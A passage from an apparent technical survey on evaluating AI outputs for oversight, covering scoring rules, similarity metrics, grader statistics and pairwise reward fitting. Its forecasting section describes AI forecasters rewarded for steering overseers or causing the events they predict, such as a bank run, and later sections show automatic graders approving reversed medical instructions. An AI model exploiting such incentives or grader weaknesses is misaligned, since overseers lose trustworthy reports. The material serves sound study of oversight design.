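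Another solution, from work by Chen and colleagues that Oesterheld and Conitzer review, is for the overseer to choose at random, with some chance of every action, and divide each score by the probability of the action taken. The adviser's expected score then no longer depends on which action the overseer favours, so the adviser does best by being honest about all of them. But an overseer who wants honest forecasts about a dangerous action has to take it occasionally. If the chance of taking it is 1 in 1,000, the score for that forecast is multiplied by 1,000.

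Hudson proposes asking at least two models and rewarding each by how much its score exceeds the average of the others. The rewards add up to zero, so a model gains nothing by steering the overseer towards a predictable action, which raises every model's score equally. The overseer believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If one model forecasts a 20% chance for patch A and the other honestly forecasts 50%, the overseer applies A and the first model loses 0.22 on average. If both forecast 20%, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the honest forecast. Hudson proves that the overseer takes the best action in every equilibrium, but the basic result assumes that all the models know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment.

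### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can influence events even if the overseer makes no decision. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) write f(p) for the true probability of an event after a forecaster announces p. They count a forecast as honest if f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate once people have reacted to it.

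Suppose that every 10 points added to the announced chance of an event raise its true chance by 2 points, and that 70% is the only honest forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the best announcement is about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. The forecaster accepts a small error in exchange for an event that is slightly easier to predict. In general, if the true chance changes by α for each unit change in the announcement, the best announcement p between 0 and 1 satisfies

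p − f(p) = α(p − ½),

so the forecaster exaggerates more when it has more influence and when the forecast is further from even odds.

Stronger influence can have much worse effects. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. The probability of a run after an announcement of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

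which allows three honest forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. Working through the quadratic rule, we find that the AI does best by announcing a run as certain, which makes the true chance 94.6%. The expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the best announcement is about 97%. Both rules reward the AI for causing the run.

Choosing a better scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes/no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honest, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules need extreme differences in penalties. If the true probability can move as much as the forecast does and the error must stay within 0.01, the penalty for a small error near a probability of 2/3 is about 130,000 times the penalty near 1/2. With three or more outcomes,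 no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring report under the quadratic rule was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

A more promising approach is to change how training uses the score. The trainer can treat the outcome probabilities as fixed when adjusting the forecast, let people react to the new forecast, and then adjust again. The forecaster gets no credit for moving the outcome. In the first example, an initial forecast of 50% leads to a true chance of 66%, a forecast of 66% leads to 69.2%, and the sequence settles at the honest forecast of 70%. This works only if nothing else in the process selects for influence on the outcome. Hudson notes that a model could still learn to compare forecasts by the scores they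 would bring, and that developers could keep whichever of many models scored best.

Honest forecasts can still do harm. In the bank example, after repeated adjustment, the newspaper prints 10% if the first forecast was below 60% and 90% if it was above. Both final forecasts are accurate, but one of them probably ruins the bank.

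## Measuring agreement with a reference answer or a trusted label

Overseers can check a forecast against later events, but they can seldom judge a summary or a piece of medical advice that way. They usually compare such outputs with something they trust, such as an expert's answer, an expert's ranking or a set of labels. This requires a measure of agreement, and one natural proposal is to treat disagreement as a distance. A distance must satisfy identity (it is zero only between identical things), symmetry (d(a, b) = d(b, a)) and the triangle inequality (d(a, c) is at most d(a, b) + d(b, c)).

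These axioms allow very crude measures. For example, all three hold if any two different texts are at distance 1. This gives exact-match grading, which marks "Paris" wrong when the reference is "Paris, France".

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that human judgments of similarity obey any of the three metric axioms. In recognition experiments, people sometimes identify an object as a different one more often than as itself. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse, and ratings of similarity showed the same asymmetry across 21 pairs of countries. Tversky questioned the triangle inequality with an example. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics at the time, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

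Tversky was describing how people judge, so an overseer needs separate reasons to drop an axiom. One reason to drop the triangle inequality, though weaker than the case against symmetry, is that a vague answer can be close to two opposite ones. Suppose "ask your doctor first" is at distance 1 from both "take the drug" and "do not take the drug". The triangle inequality then puts the two opposite instructions at most 2 apart. An overseer who considers the wrong instruction ten times as bad as the vague answer, whichever instruction is correct, therefore needs a measure that violates the triangle inequality.

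### Omissions and additions

Tversky's alternative describes each object by a set of features. Let A be the features of the answer and B those of the reference. The main axioms are:

- Matching: similarity depends only on the shared features, the features found only in A and the features found only in B.
- Monotonicity: similarity rises when shared features are added or unshared ones are removed.
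- Independence: if two pairs of objects have the same value on one of these three parts, changing that value for both pairs does not change which pair is more similar.

Two technical axioms require a rich enough supply of features and make equal differences count equally in all three parts. Tversky proved that similarity must then have the form

S(a, b) = θf(shared) − αf(only in the answer) − βf(only in the reference),

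where f measures the importance of a set of features and the weights θ, α and β are not negative. This is the contrast model. It is symmetric for every pair of texts only if α = β.

Suppose a short text gives a drug's dose and timetable, and a long text adds a warning against alcohol. For one drug the warning is essential, so the long text is the reference, and a model that writes the short text has omitted a required warning. For another drug alcohol is harmless, so the short text is the reference, and a model that writes the long one has added a needless warning. The two cases compare the same two texts, so every symmetric measure gives them the same grade. If each feature has importance 1 and θ = 1, the contrast model gives:

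| | α = 1, β = 1 | α = 0.2, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the required warning | 1 | −3 |
| Adds the needless warning | 1 | 1.8 |

Making the warning more important does not help while α = β, because it raises both penalties equally, so the overseer has to give up symmetry and use different values for α and β.

Human graders may have the opposite asymmetry. Tversky found that when people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a and give its distinctive features more weight than b's, so α is larger than β. If graders do this when asked how similar an answer is to the reference, they will penalize additions more than omissions. Asking how similar the reference is to the answer should reverse the effect. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) presents a version of the formula whose weights can be learned in training. An overseer who fits these weights to ordinary similarity ratings could learn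 the wrong asymmetry.

Tversky also considered a ratio version:

f(shared) / [f(shared) + αf(only in the answer) + βf(only in the reference)].

Several standard metrics are special cases of the ratio version. If the features are words of equal importance, α = β = ½ gives word-level F1, a common score for short answers. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives precision, the share of the answer that also appears in the reference, and swapping the two values gives recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers. The ratio version violates independence because the amount that both answers omit can change which one scores higher. Suppose one answer shares one point with its reference and adds two, while another shares two and adds six. If neither omits anything, the first has the higher F1, 0.50 to 0.40. If both omit 20 points, the second has the higher F1, 0.13 to 0.08. The contrast model ranks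 the two answers in the same order in both cases.

All these formulas depend on a list of features that somebody has to write. *On the similarity of features* raises the objection that we identify features by judging similarity in the first place. A grader who looks for "warns against alcohol" must still decide whether "best avoided at parties" counts. The list doesn't remove judgment, but it is still useful because it breaks one vague judgment into several narrower ones.

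People's similarity judgments may not fit any single formula. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found reliable cycles, in which people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. No score that gives each pair of objects one number can reproduce these cycles. They also found that the judgments depended on which objects were shown together, so a grader who sees several answers at once may grade each one differently than if it had appeared alone.

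Medical evaluations often count the two kinds of error separately. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* distinguishes omission errors, which are missed findings, from commission errors, which are unsupported findings. It warns that similarity to a reference does not show whether a report missed a critical lesion. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, GPT-4 rewrote 20 guidelines, and the new versions were compared with the originals using BERTScore, which measures similarity through word embeddings. They scored between 0.88 and 0.96, while two professional translations of the same sentence average about 0.82. Three pharmacists still checked each guideline for omissions, additions and changes in meaning, which a single similarity score cannot separate.

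### What cosine similarity leaves out

Many automatic graders use a language model to turn each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and then compare the embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is u·v/(|u||v|), the cosine of the angle between them. This formula ignores the magnitudes of u and v and which text is the reference. It reduces every difference to one angle, so it cannot show whether an answer lacks a warning or has an extra one. If the encoder does not receive the question as input, the score cannot take the question into account.

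One minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings is not a distance, because it violates the triangle inequality. If three embeddings point at 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer two are 1 apart, which is more than the sum of the two steps. The angle does satisfy the triangle inequality.

Whether a grader detects the word "not" depends on the encoder rather than the formula, and many encoders handle it badly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about Fulbright grants with two edited versions. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), a pair of contradictory answers has an average similarity of 0.91.

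Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that uses such scores to make decisions. One program was supposed to detect rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original, and raised an alarm if the cosine fell below 0.60. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, along with all 15 faithful ones. One of the 56 changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and its cosine was 0.96. The program did worst on changes such as "must" to "should", which usually scored higher than faithful rewrites.

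Frias also tested a ready-made answer grader that accepts any answer with a similarity of at least 0.8. Across nine encoder set-ups, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. It accepted right answers at a rate only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points higher.

Reversing an instruction usually changes a word or two, while restating it faithfully changes most of them. In Frias's test material, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements about 6%. A score that depends on wording will tend to be higher for the reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that overlapped equally with the original, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons. Some embeddings do contain information that distinguishes reversals from paraphrases, but no fixed cut-off separated the two well. The samples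 were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, and one person labelled them.

BERTScore has a similar problem. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses. BERTScore scored conclusions based on the correct studies almost the same as false ones based on negated material. For Gemini Flash 2.5, the averages were 0.855 and 0.845. For four of the six model set-ups, the false conclusions averaged slightly higher.

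Word-level F1, which measures how many words two texts share, can also misjudge whether they agree. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" score 0.75, while a correct paraphrase with no shared words scores zero. Even so, *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) found that word-level F1 worked better than embedding scores for comparing an original instruction with one inferred from a model's response. One reason it gives is that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings but no words in common.

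Models trained to detect whether one text implies another make different mistakes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, such models gave pairs like "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris" an average similarity of only 0.27. Frias tried one as a replacement for the cosine, and it did little better than chance on newly written material. An overseer should therefore test any replacement on examples by a different writer, since the relation between wording and meaning can vary between writers.

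### Counting disagreements between rankings

Sometimes the reference is a ranking. An expert might rank incident reports by urgency, and the overseer might want to know how closely a model's ranking agrees. John Kemeny listed five axioms for such a distance in 1959 and later published the uniqueness proof with Laurie Snell. One ranking lies between two others if, for every pair of items, it agrees with at least one of them. The axioms are:

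- Metric: the measure is a distance in the sense defined above.
- Betweenness: if R′ lies between R and R″, then d(R, R″) = d(R, R′) + d(R′, R″).
- Relabelling symmetry: renaming the items changes no distance. (The literature calls this neutrality, but it is unrelated to Selten's axiom.)
- Reducibility: deleting items that both rankings place identically at the top or bottom changes nothing.
- Normalization: the smallest positive distance is 1.

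For rankings without ties, the only measure that satisfies all the axioms is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. This is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other.

An error at the top therefore counts as much as an error at the bottom. The other axioms imply this result even without reducibility. Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri (2012) showed this for rankings without ties in *A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation*, and Can and Storcken (2013) proved it for rankings that allow ties in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*.

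The key step is to show that swapping two adjacent items moves a ranking the same distance wherever the swap occurs. Three items are enough to show this. By relabelling symmetry, the distance depends only on the swap's position. Let c₁ be the distance for swapping the first two items and c₂ the distance for swapping the last two. We can turn ABC into CBA through BAC and BCA, for a total of c₁ + c₂ + c₁, or through ACB and CAB, for a total of c₂ + c₁ + c₂. All four intermediate rankings lie between ABC and CBA, so betweenness makes both totals equal to the distance from ABC to CBA. Hence c₁ = c₂, and the same argument works further down a longer list.

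Farnoud and colleagues weaken betweenness so that errors at the top of a ranking can count more. When two rankings disagree on more than one pair, the weaker version requires the distances to add up for at least one ranking in between, instead of for all of them. The possible measures are then exactly those that assign a weight to each swap of adjacent positions and take the smallest total weight of any sequence of swaps that turns one ranking into the other. In their example, a list of the ten best cities to live in, swapping positions i and i + 1 has weight 0.9 to the power i − 1. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna at the top therefore gives a distance of 1, and swapping Toronto and Calgary in fourth and fifth place gives 0.73 (the paper gives 0.66, which uses a power one too high). *Weighted distances between preferences* (2014) studies a wider class of position-weighted measures and finds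 that the smallest-total-weight version is the only one that is a true distance and generalizes Kemeny's.

If c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, the shortest route from ABC to CBA now has length 2. BAC still lies between them, but the route through it has length 2.5. Distances therefore no longer add up along every route, a loss few overseers would mind.

Putting the most weight at the top is not always right. Suppose staff have time to read two of five reports. Swapping the first and second changes nothing, because staff read both, but swapping the second and third makes them miss a report they should have read. The overseer should then give a weight of 1 to a swap between positions 2 and 3 and a weight of 0 to any other swap. Farnoud and colleagues allow zero weights, provided we accept that different rankings can be at distance zero. The measure then counts the reports that belong in the top two but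 are missing from the model's top two.

Relabelling symmetry is the axiom to reject if one particular report matters more than the rest. Can and Storcken describe a distance that gives double weight to every disagreement involving a chosen item. It still satisfies betweenness, and an overseer could use it when one report concerns a possible catastrophe.

Kemeny's distance also gives a rule for merging several judges' rankings, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to theirs. Lederer (2024) points out in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that this rule ignores how far apart each judge placed two options.

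### Grader labels and trusted labels

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 transcripts of a model's conversations, and careful human review has found 10 of them harmful. An automatic grader labels the same transcripts "harmful" or "safe". A grader that always answers "safe" agrees with the human labels 99% of the time. Compare it with two graders that do some work:

| | Harmful found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Cohen's kappa | Matthews coefficient |
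|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | undefined, usually set to 0 |
| Sensitive grader | 8 | 40 | 95.8% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Selective grader | 4 | 2 | 99.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

F1 is 2H / (2H + M + F), where H is the number of harmful transcripts the grader finds, M is the number it misses, and F is the number of false alarms. Cohen's kappa is the grader's improvement in accuracy over random labels that use "harmful" as often as the grader does, divided by the largest possible improvement. Accuracy can rank a grader that flags nothing above one that finds eight out of ten harmful transcripts.

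Gösgens and colleagues checked these measures against a list of properties. For two classes, they found that all four reach their maximum only under perfect agreement, stay the same if the grader's labels and the trusted labels trade places, and rise when the grader corrects a mistake. (F1 is an exception to the last property while the grader finds no harmful transcripts, since it stays at zero.) They differ on the remaining properties:

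| | Accuracy | F1 | Cohen's kappa | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class symmetry: exchanging the names "harmful" and "safe" changes nothing | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Minimal agreement: the lowest score means that every label is wrong | yes | no | no | yes |
| Strong monotonicity: adding a correct label or deleting a wrong one raises the score | yes | no | no | yes |
| Distance: the score converts linearly into a distance | yes | no | no | no |
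| Constant baseline: random guessing has the same expected score however often it says "harmful" | no | no | yes | yes |

F1's lack of class symmetry matters in practice. If we treat "safe" as the class to find, the grader that always answers "safe" scores 0.995 instead of 0. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) tested a reward model on answers of which 86.86% were correct. Calling every answer correct would earn an F1 of 0.93 with "correct" as the class to find, so the paper focuses on whether the model can detect incorrect answers.

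Kappa lacks minimal agreement. A grader that gets every one of the 1,000 transcripts wrong has a kappa of −0.02, which looks like random guessing, even though reversing its labels would make them all correct. The Matthews coefficient for the same grader is −1, its lowest possible value. Kappa also fails strong monotonicity because deleting mistakes can lower it, though only for graders that do worse than chance. F1 fails strong monotonicity because it ignores safe transcripts that the grader correctly passes.

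No column of the table has "yes" for both distance and constant baseline, and the impossibility theorem explains why. Suppose 1 transcript in 1,000 is harmful, and let d measure the disagreement with the trusted labels:

- d₁ is the disagreement for missing it and raising one false alarm.
- d₂ is the disagreement for finding it and raising one false alarm.
- d₃ is the disagreement for missing it and raising two false alarms.

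A grader that flags one transcript at random finds the harmful one with probability 1/1,000, and its disagreement is then zero. One that flags two at random finds it with probability 2/1,000. A constant baseline makes their average disagreements equal, so

999d₁ = 2d₂ + 998d₃.

Suppose one labelling flags the harmful transcript, a second flags a safe one, and a third flags both. The first two are d₁ apart, and each is d₂ from the third, so the triangle inequality gives d₁ ≤ 2d₂. Substituting this into the equation gives 998d₁ ≥ 998d₃, so the extra false alarm does not make the disagreement worse, which violates monotonicity. The argument works for any set of three or more transcripts, so no measure can have all three properties.

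The Matthews coefficient is the cosine similarity between the two lists of labels after we subtract each list's average. It therefore fails the distance requirement, as cosine similarity does, but its arccosine satisfies the triangle inequality.

The distance property is useful when the trusted labels contain errors. If a grader disagrees with the labels on 0.8% of transcripts, and the labels disagree with the truth on 1%, the grader disagrees with the truth on at most 1.8%. The constant baseline matters more when graders flag very different numbers of transcripts, because the grader that flags fewer gets a higher accuracy even if both are guessing.

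Measures can produce very different rankings on real data. Gösgens and colleagues compared six versions of a Yandex rain forecaster that used different thresholds for predicting rain. Accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on rainy cases and on dry ones) ranked pairs of versions differently 96.5% of the time. Kappa and F1 differed 3.3% of the time.

An overseer may instead want to know only how many transcripts are harmful, not which ones. Misses and false alarms then cancel out, so a grader that misses all 10 harmful transcripts and flags 10 safe ones still gets the number right. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, lists properties of measures for this task and finds that no existing measure has all the desirable ones. One of these properties, impartiality, requires a measure to penalize overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally,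 unless the overseer says that one is worse.

### Choosing by cost

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) argues that the gains and losses from a classifier's decisions should determine the whole measure. Its example is a factory that sorts components into long-lasting and short-lived ones. Classifier B beats classifier A on accuracy (0.75 to 0.62), F1 (0.77 to 0.59) and the Matthews coefficient (0.51 to 0.24). But B more often puts short-lived components in the wrong device, which causes a loss of 335 each time, far more than the other mistake. When gains and losses are counted, A earns 3.5 per component and B loses 3.5.

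They conclude that a measure should multiply the frequency of each combination of assigned label and true label by its value to the user, then add up the results. Accuracy has this form, with a value of 1 for every correct label and 0 for every mistake. F1 and the Matthews coefficient do not, even after rescaling, so whatever values the user assigns, both measures rank some pairs of classifiers wrongly.

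In the transcript example, suppose a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 100, the errors total 1,000 for always answering "safe", 240 for the sensitive grader and 602 for the selective one. The sensitive grader is best, although accuracy, F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient all rank the selective one above it. The overseer doesn't need an exact ratio, because the sensitive grader has the lowest total whenever a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

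Overseers often object that they do not know how bad each kind of error is. Dyrland and colleagues answer that someone unsure of a value should use the average of the possibilities. If a miss is equally likely to be 50 or 150 times as bad as a false alarm, the overseer should use 100. They also report that even when the chosen values are off by almost 20% of the highest value, using them misranks fewer classifiers on average than using many popular measures.

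Balanced accuracy contains a hidden assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 10 harmful and 990 safe transcripts, it ranks graders as if a miss were 99 times as bad. With 20 harmful and 980 safe, the ratio drops to 49. Dyrland and colleagues reject balanced accuracy for this reason, since the harm done by one missed transcript should not depend on how many others are in the test set.

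The cost formula also relies on an axiom, that the costs of separate mistakes add up. This is reasonable for components in a factory, but it can fail in oversight. Suppose all 10 harmful transcripts come from one attacker, and finding any of them starts an investigation that uncovers the rest. Both working graders then catch the attacker, but the selective one raises 2 false alarms instead of 40. The overseer should then add up costs over attackers instead of transcripts. The argument for costs is still sound, but the overseer has to decide what to count before assigning values.

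### Checking a measure

The first check is to swap the arguments. For texts, this means grading the reference against the answer. If the score never changes, the measure cannot treat a missing warning as worse than an extra one. For labels, the swap exchanges misses and false alarms, so the sensitive grader's 2 misses and 40 false alarms become 40 misses and 2 false alarms. Its cost rises from 240 to 4,002, but its accuracy, F1, kappa and Matthews coefficient stay the same.

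Next, the overseer should score methods that ignore the input. For labels, these are always answering "safe", always answering "harmful", and flagging various numbers of transcripts at random. For texts, one such method is giving the same stock reply to every question. The overseer should also score a copy of each reference with the key instruction reversed, alongside a correct answer in different words. If the reversed copy scores higher, the measure is rewarding wording over meaning. Scores also depend on the mix of test cases. The program that approved every rewrite in Frias's audit was right about only 15 of 71, but it would have been right 95% of the time on a set with 95 faithful rewrites and 5 reversals.

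Finally, the overseer should change the share of harmful cases while keeping each grader's error rates fixed. Suppose 10 transcripts in 100,000 are harmful, instead of 10 in 1,000. The costs, with a miss still worth 100 false alarms, become:

| | 10 harmful in 1,000 | 10 harmful in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitive grader | 240 | 4,240 |
| Selective grader | 602 | 802 |

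The sensitive grader goes from best to worst because it now raises 4,040 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 88% in both cases, so that measure does not reflect the change. Its kappa falls from 0.26 to 0.004 although the grader has not changed, so kappa values from sets with different shares of harm are not comparable. Test sets often contain extra harmful cases so that there are enough to measure. An overseer who uses such a set should measure the error rates on it, then calculate the expected loss using the share of harm expected in use.

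## Ranking answers from pairwise comparisons

When there is no trusted reference to compare an answer with, an overseer can show a judge two answers and ask which is better. The judge may be a person or a model. The verdicts give a percentage for each pair of answers, and the overseer has to turn these percentages into one ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer x a number r(x) and assumes that

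P(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here P(x ≻ y) is the chance that a judge prefers x to y. Two answers with equal numbers each win half the time, and an answer whose number is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time.

### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived this form from an axiom about choosing one option from a menu. Let P(a, M) be the probability of choosing a from menu M. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, state the axiom as follows. For any smaller menu M′ that contains a and lies within M,

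P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × (the probability that the choice from M falls in M′).

If we write the same equation for another option b in M′ and divide the first equation by the second, the last factor cancels. The ratio of P(a, M) to P(b, M) is therefore the same on every menu that contains both options, which is Luce's form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The Bradley–Terry form follows if every probability is positive. Let v(a) be the probability of choosing a from the menu of all options. By the axiom, P(a, M) equals v(a) divided by the sum of v over the options in M. When M contains only a and b, this is v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), which equals σ(r(a) − r(b)) with r = ln v.

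The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that duplicate options break Luce's axiom. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) illustrates the objection with a traveller who chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time. If there are three buses that differ only in colour, the traveller should still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Luce's axiom instead keeps the ratio of each bus to the train at 3 to 2, which cuts the train's share to 2/11, or 18%.

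The same mistake can happen in reverse. In a choice between the train and one bus, people pick the bus 60% of the time. But someone who saw only the choices from the menu of four would find that people chose the train twice as often as any one bus, and the axiom would then imply that the train beats a bus 67% of the time. An overseer can misjudge an answer in this way by asking judges to pick the best of four when the other three are paraphrases of each other.

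Pairwise comparisons avoid this form of the problem because no menu has more than two options. On pairs Luce's axiom has no content at all, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out, and a different condition does its work. Luce's product rule requires that for any three options

P(a ≻ b) × P(b ≻ c) × P(c ≻ a) = P(b ≻ a) × P(c ≻ b) × P(a ≻ c).

If the product rule holds and all probabilities are positive, we can fix any answer c and set v(x) = P(x ≻ c)/P(c ≻ x). Then a beats b with odds of v(a) to v(b), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

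An overseer can test the product rule only if the comparisons form loops, such as a against b, b against c and c against a. When developers generate two new answers for every comparison, each answer appears in only one comparison, so there are no loops. Any set of verdicts then fits the model perfectly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the model is correct.

Even a well-tested fit to pairwise choices is weak evidence about choices among three or more options. In Louis Thurstone's theory, each option makes an impression that varies between occasions, and the judge picks the option with the strongest impression. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that several distributions of these impressions give exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs, but only one also satisfies Luce's axiom for choices among three.

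### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

Real verdicts rarely obey the product rule exactly, and the fit then has to compromise. It chooses the numbers that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose that judges compare every pair of answers equally often and that each answer can have any number. The pair x and y contributes

P(x ≻ y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) + P(y ≻ x) ln σ(r(y) − r(x))

to the total that the fit maximizes. The derivative of ln σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so if we raise r(x) slightly, this contribution changes at the rate P(x ≻ y) − σ(r(x) − r(y)). At the best fit these rates must add up to zero over all of x's opponents:

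Σ P(x ≻ y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)), summing over every y other than x.

Dividing the left-hand side by the number of opponents gives the Borda score of x, which is its average probability of beating another answer in the pool. The fit therefore matches each answer's total wins, even where it gets individual pairs wrong.

We add ½ to both sides, as if x had also been compared with itself. The right-hand side is then f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over every answer y in the pool, including x. Since f is the same for all answers and always increases with t, one answer has a higher fitted number than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

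*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and traces the equation for total wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, includes a proof of the same fact for models tested on the same tasks, showing that Elo ratings, which are rescaled Bradley–Terry numbers, put the models in the same order as their average win rates. Developers often add a penalty on large values of r to keep the numbers finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the ranking still follows the Borda score, because the penalty only adds a multiple of r(x) to the right-hand side.

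The result depends on the two assumptions. If judges compare some pairs more often than others, wins in those pairs count for more. When one neural network scores every answer, the scores cannot be set independently, which can cause failures of unanimity, covered in a later section.

### Three answers and some paraphrases

Suppose judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. A beats both of the others, but its Borda score depends on the pool:

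| Answers in the pool | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.575 | 0.625 | B |
| A, B, C and one paraphrase of A | 0.55 | 0.567 | B |
| A, B, C and three paraphrases of A | 0.53 | 0.52 | A |

The table assumes that a paraphrase ties with the original and does as well as the original against every other answer. No judge changes a verdict about A and B from one row to the next.

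Whether A ranks above B depends on how much better A does than B against each opponent in the pool. Against A, A would draw and B wins 45%, so A does 5 points better. Against B, A wins 55% and B would draw, so A again does 5 points better. Against C, A does 20 points worse. A therefore leads only if the pool has more than four copies of A and B, in any mixture, for each copy of C. Paraphrases of B would help A just as much as paraphrases of A, so someone who wants A to win could add either.

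The verdicts are far from satisfying the product rule, because the two products should be equal but are 0.176 and 0.054. When the model is fitted to all three answers, it predicts that judges prefer A to B 46.5% of the time, but they actually do so 55% of the time.

If the product rule held, the choice of pool could not reverse the order of two answers, because the answer with the higher v would do better against every opponent. Gul and colleagues prove a kind of converse. They require that if A does better than B against one rival, A also does better against any other, and they apply this to groups of options as well as single ones. If the options are varied enough, only Luce's rule meets this requirement.

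Training can greatly magnify small differences in fitted reward. In the standard set-up that Halpern and colleagues describe, the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's fitted reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. With β = 10, a reward fitted to A and B alone multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by 7.4. Adding C to the pool before fitting divides those odds by 4.1.

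Some developers replace each percentage with the majority's choice before fitting. A then wins both of its contests and stays ahead of B when C joins. But a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one, and in other examples the ranking still depends on which other answers are in the pool. Arrow's theorem, which the next section covers, limits how well any rule for merging rankings can avoid such trade-offs.

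### Robustness to approximate clones

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so a pool can easily contain four paraphrases of one reply and a single copy of another. Procaccia and colleagues define a property that would make this harmless. A fitting method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε above zero such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one

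- gives the two answers rewards that differ by at most δ, and
- changes the reward of every answer already in the pool by at most δ.

The definition applies only when the percentages in the data match those in the whole population of judges. When there are few verdicts, a paraphrase does add information, because judging it is almost the same as judging the original again.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit lacks this property. In their counterexample, three groups of judges compare three options, whose Borda scores are 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47. Adding an exact copy of the last option changes the first two scores to 0.51 and 0.535, so the second option takes the lead. Exact copies are easy to merge before fitting, but near copies are harder to handle because merging all answers closer than some cut-off makes the rewards jump when the distance between two answers crosses it.

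Their remedy is to give each answer a weight. They represent answers as points in a space and let w(x) be the share of the space that is closer to x than to any other answer in the pool. The weighted loss is

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x ≻ y) ln σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over ordered pairs of answers and λ sets the size of the penalty on large rewards. In one of their examples, three answers sit at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a fourth at (0.9, 1), close to the last, the weights become 0.34, 0.24, 0.025 and 0.395. The newcomer takes nearly all its weight from its neighbour, and the other two answers lose little.

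This loss is robust to approximate clones, provided that judges' preferences change only gradually with distance. It ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight. If A, B and C start with a third of the weight each, and paraphrases of A merely share A's third, the scores stay at 0.55 for A and 0.583 for B however many paraphrases there are. (These scores count an answer's draw with itself.)

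Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave romance the highest average reward on the original data and art the highest after they added near-copies. The weighted fit barely changed. Because they built the data to contain clones and used simulated judges, the experiment shows that the problem can occur but, as they acknowledge, not how often. The theory also assumes many verdicts on each pair, while in practice a pair may get only one.

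### Who decides which answers are close

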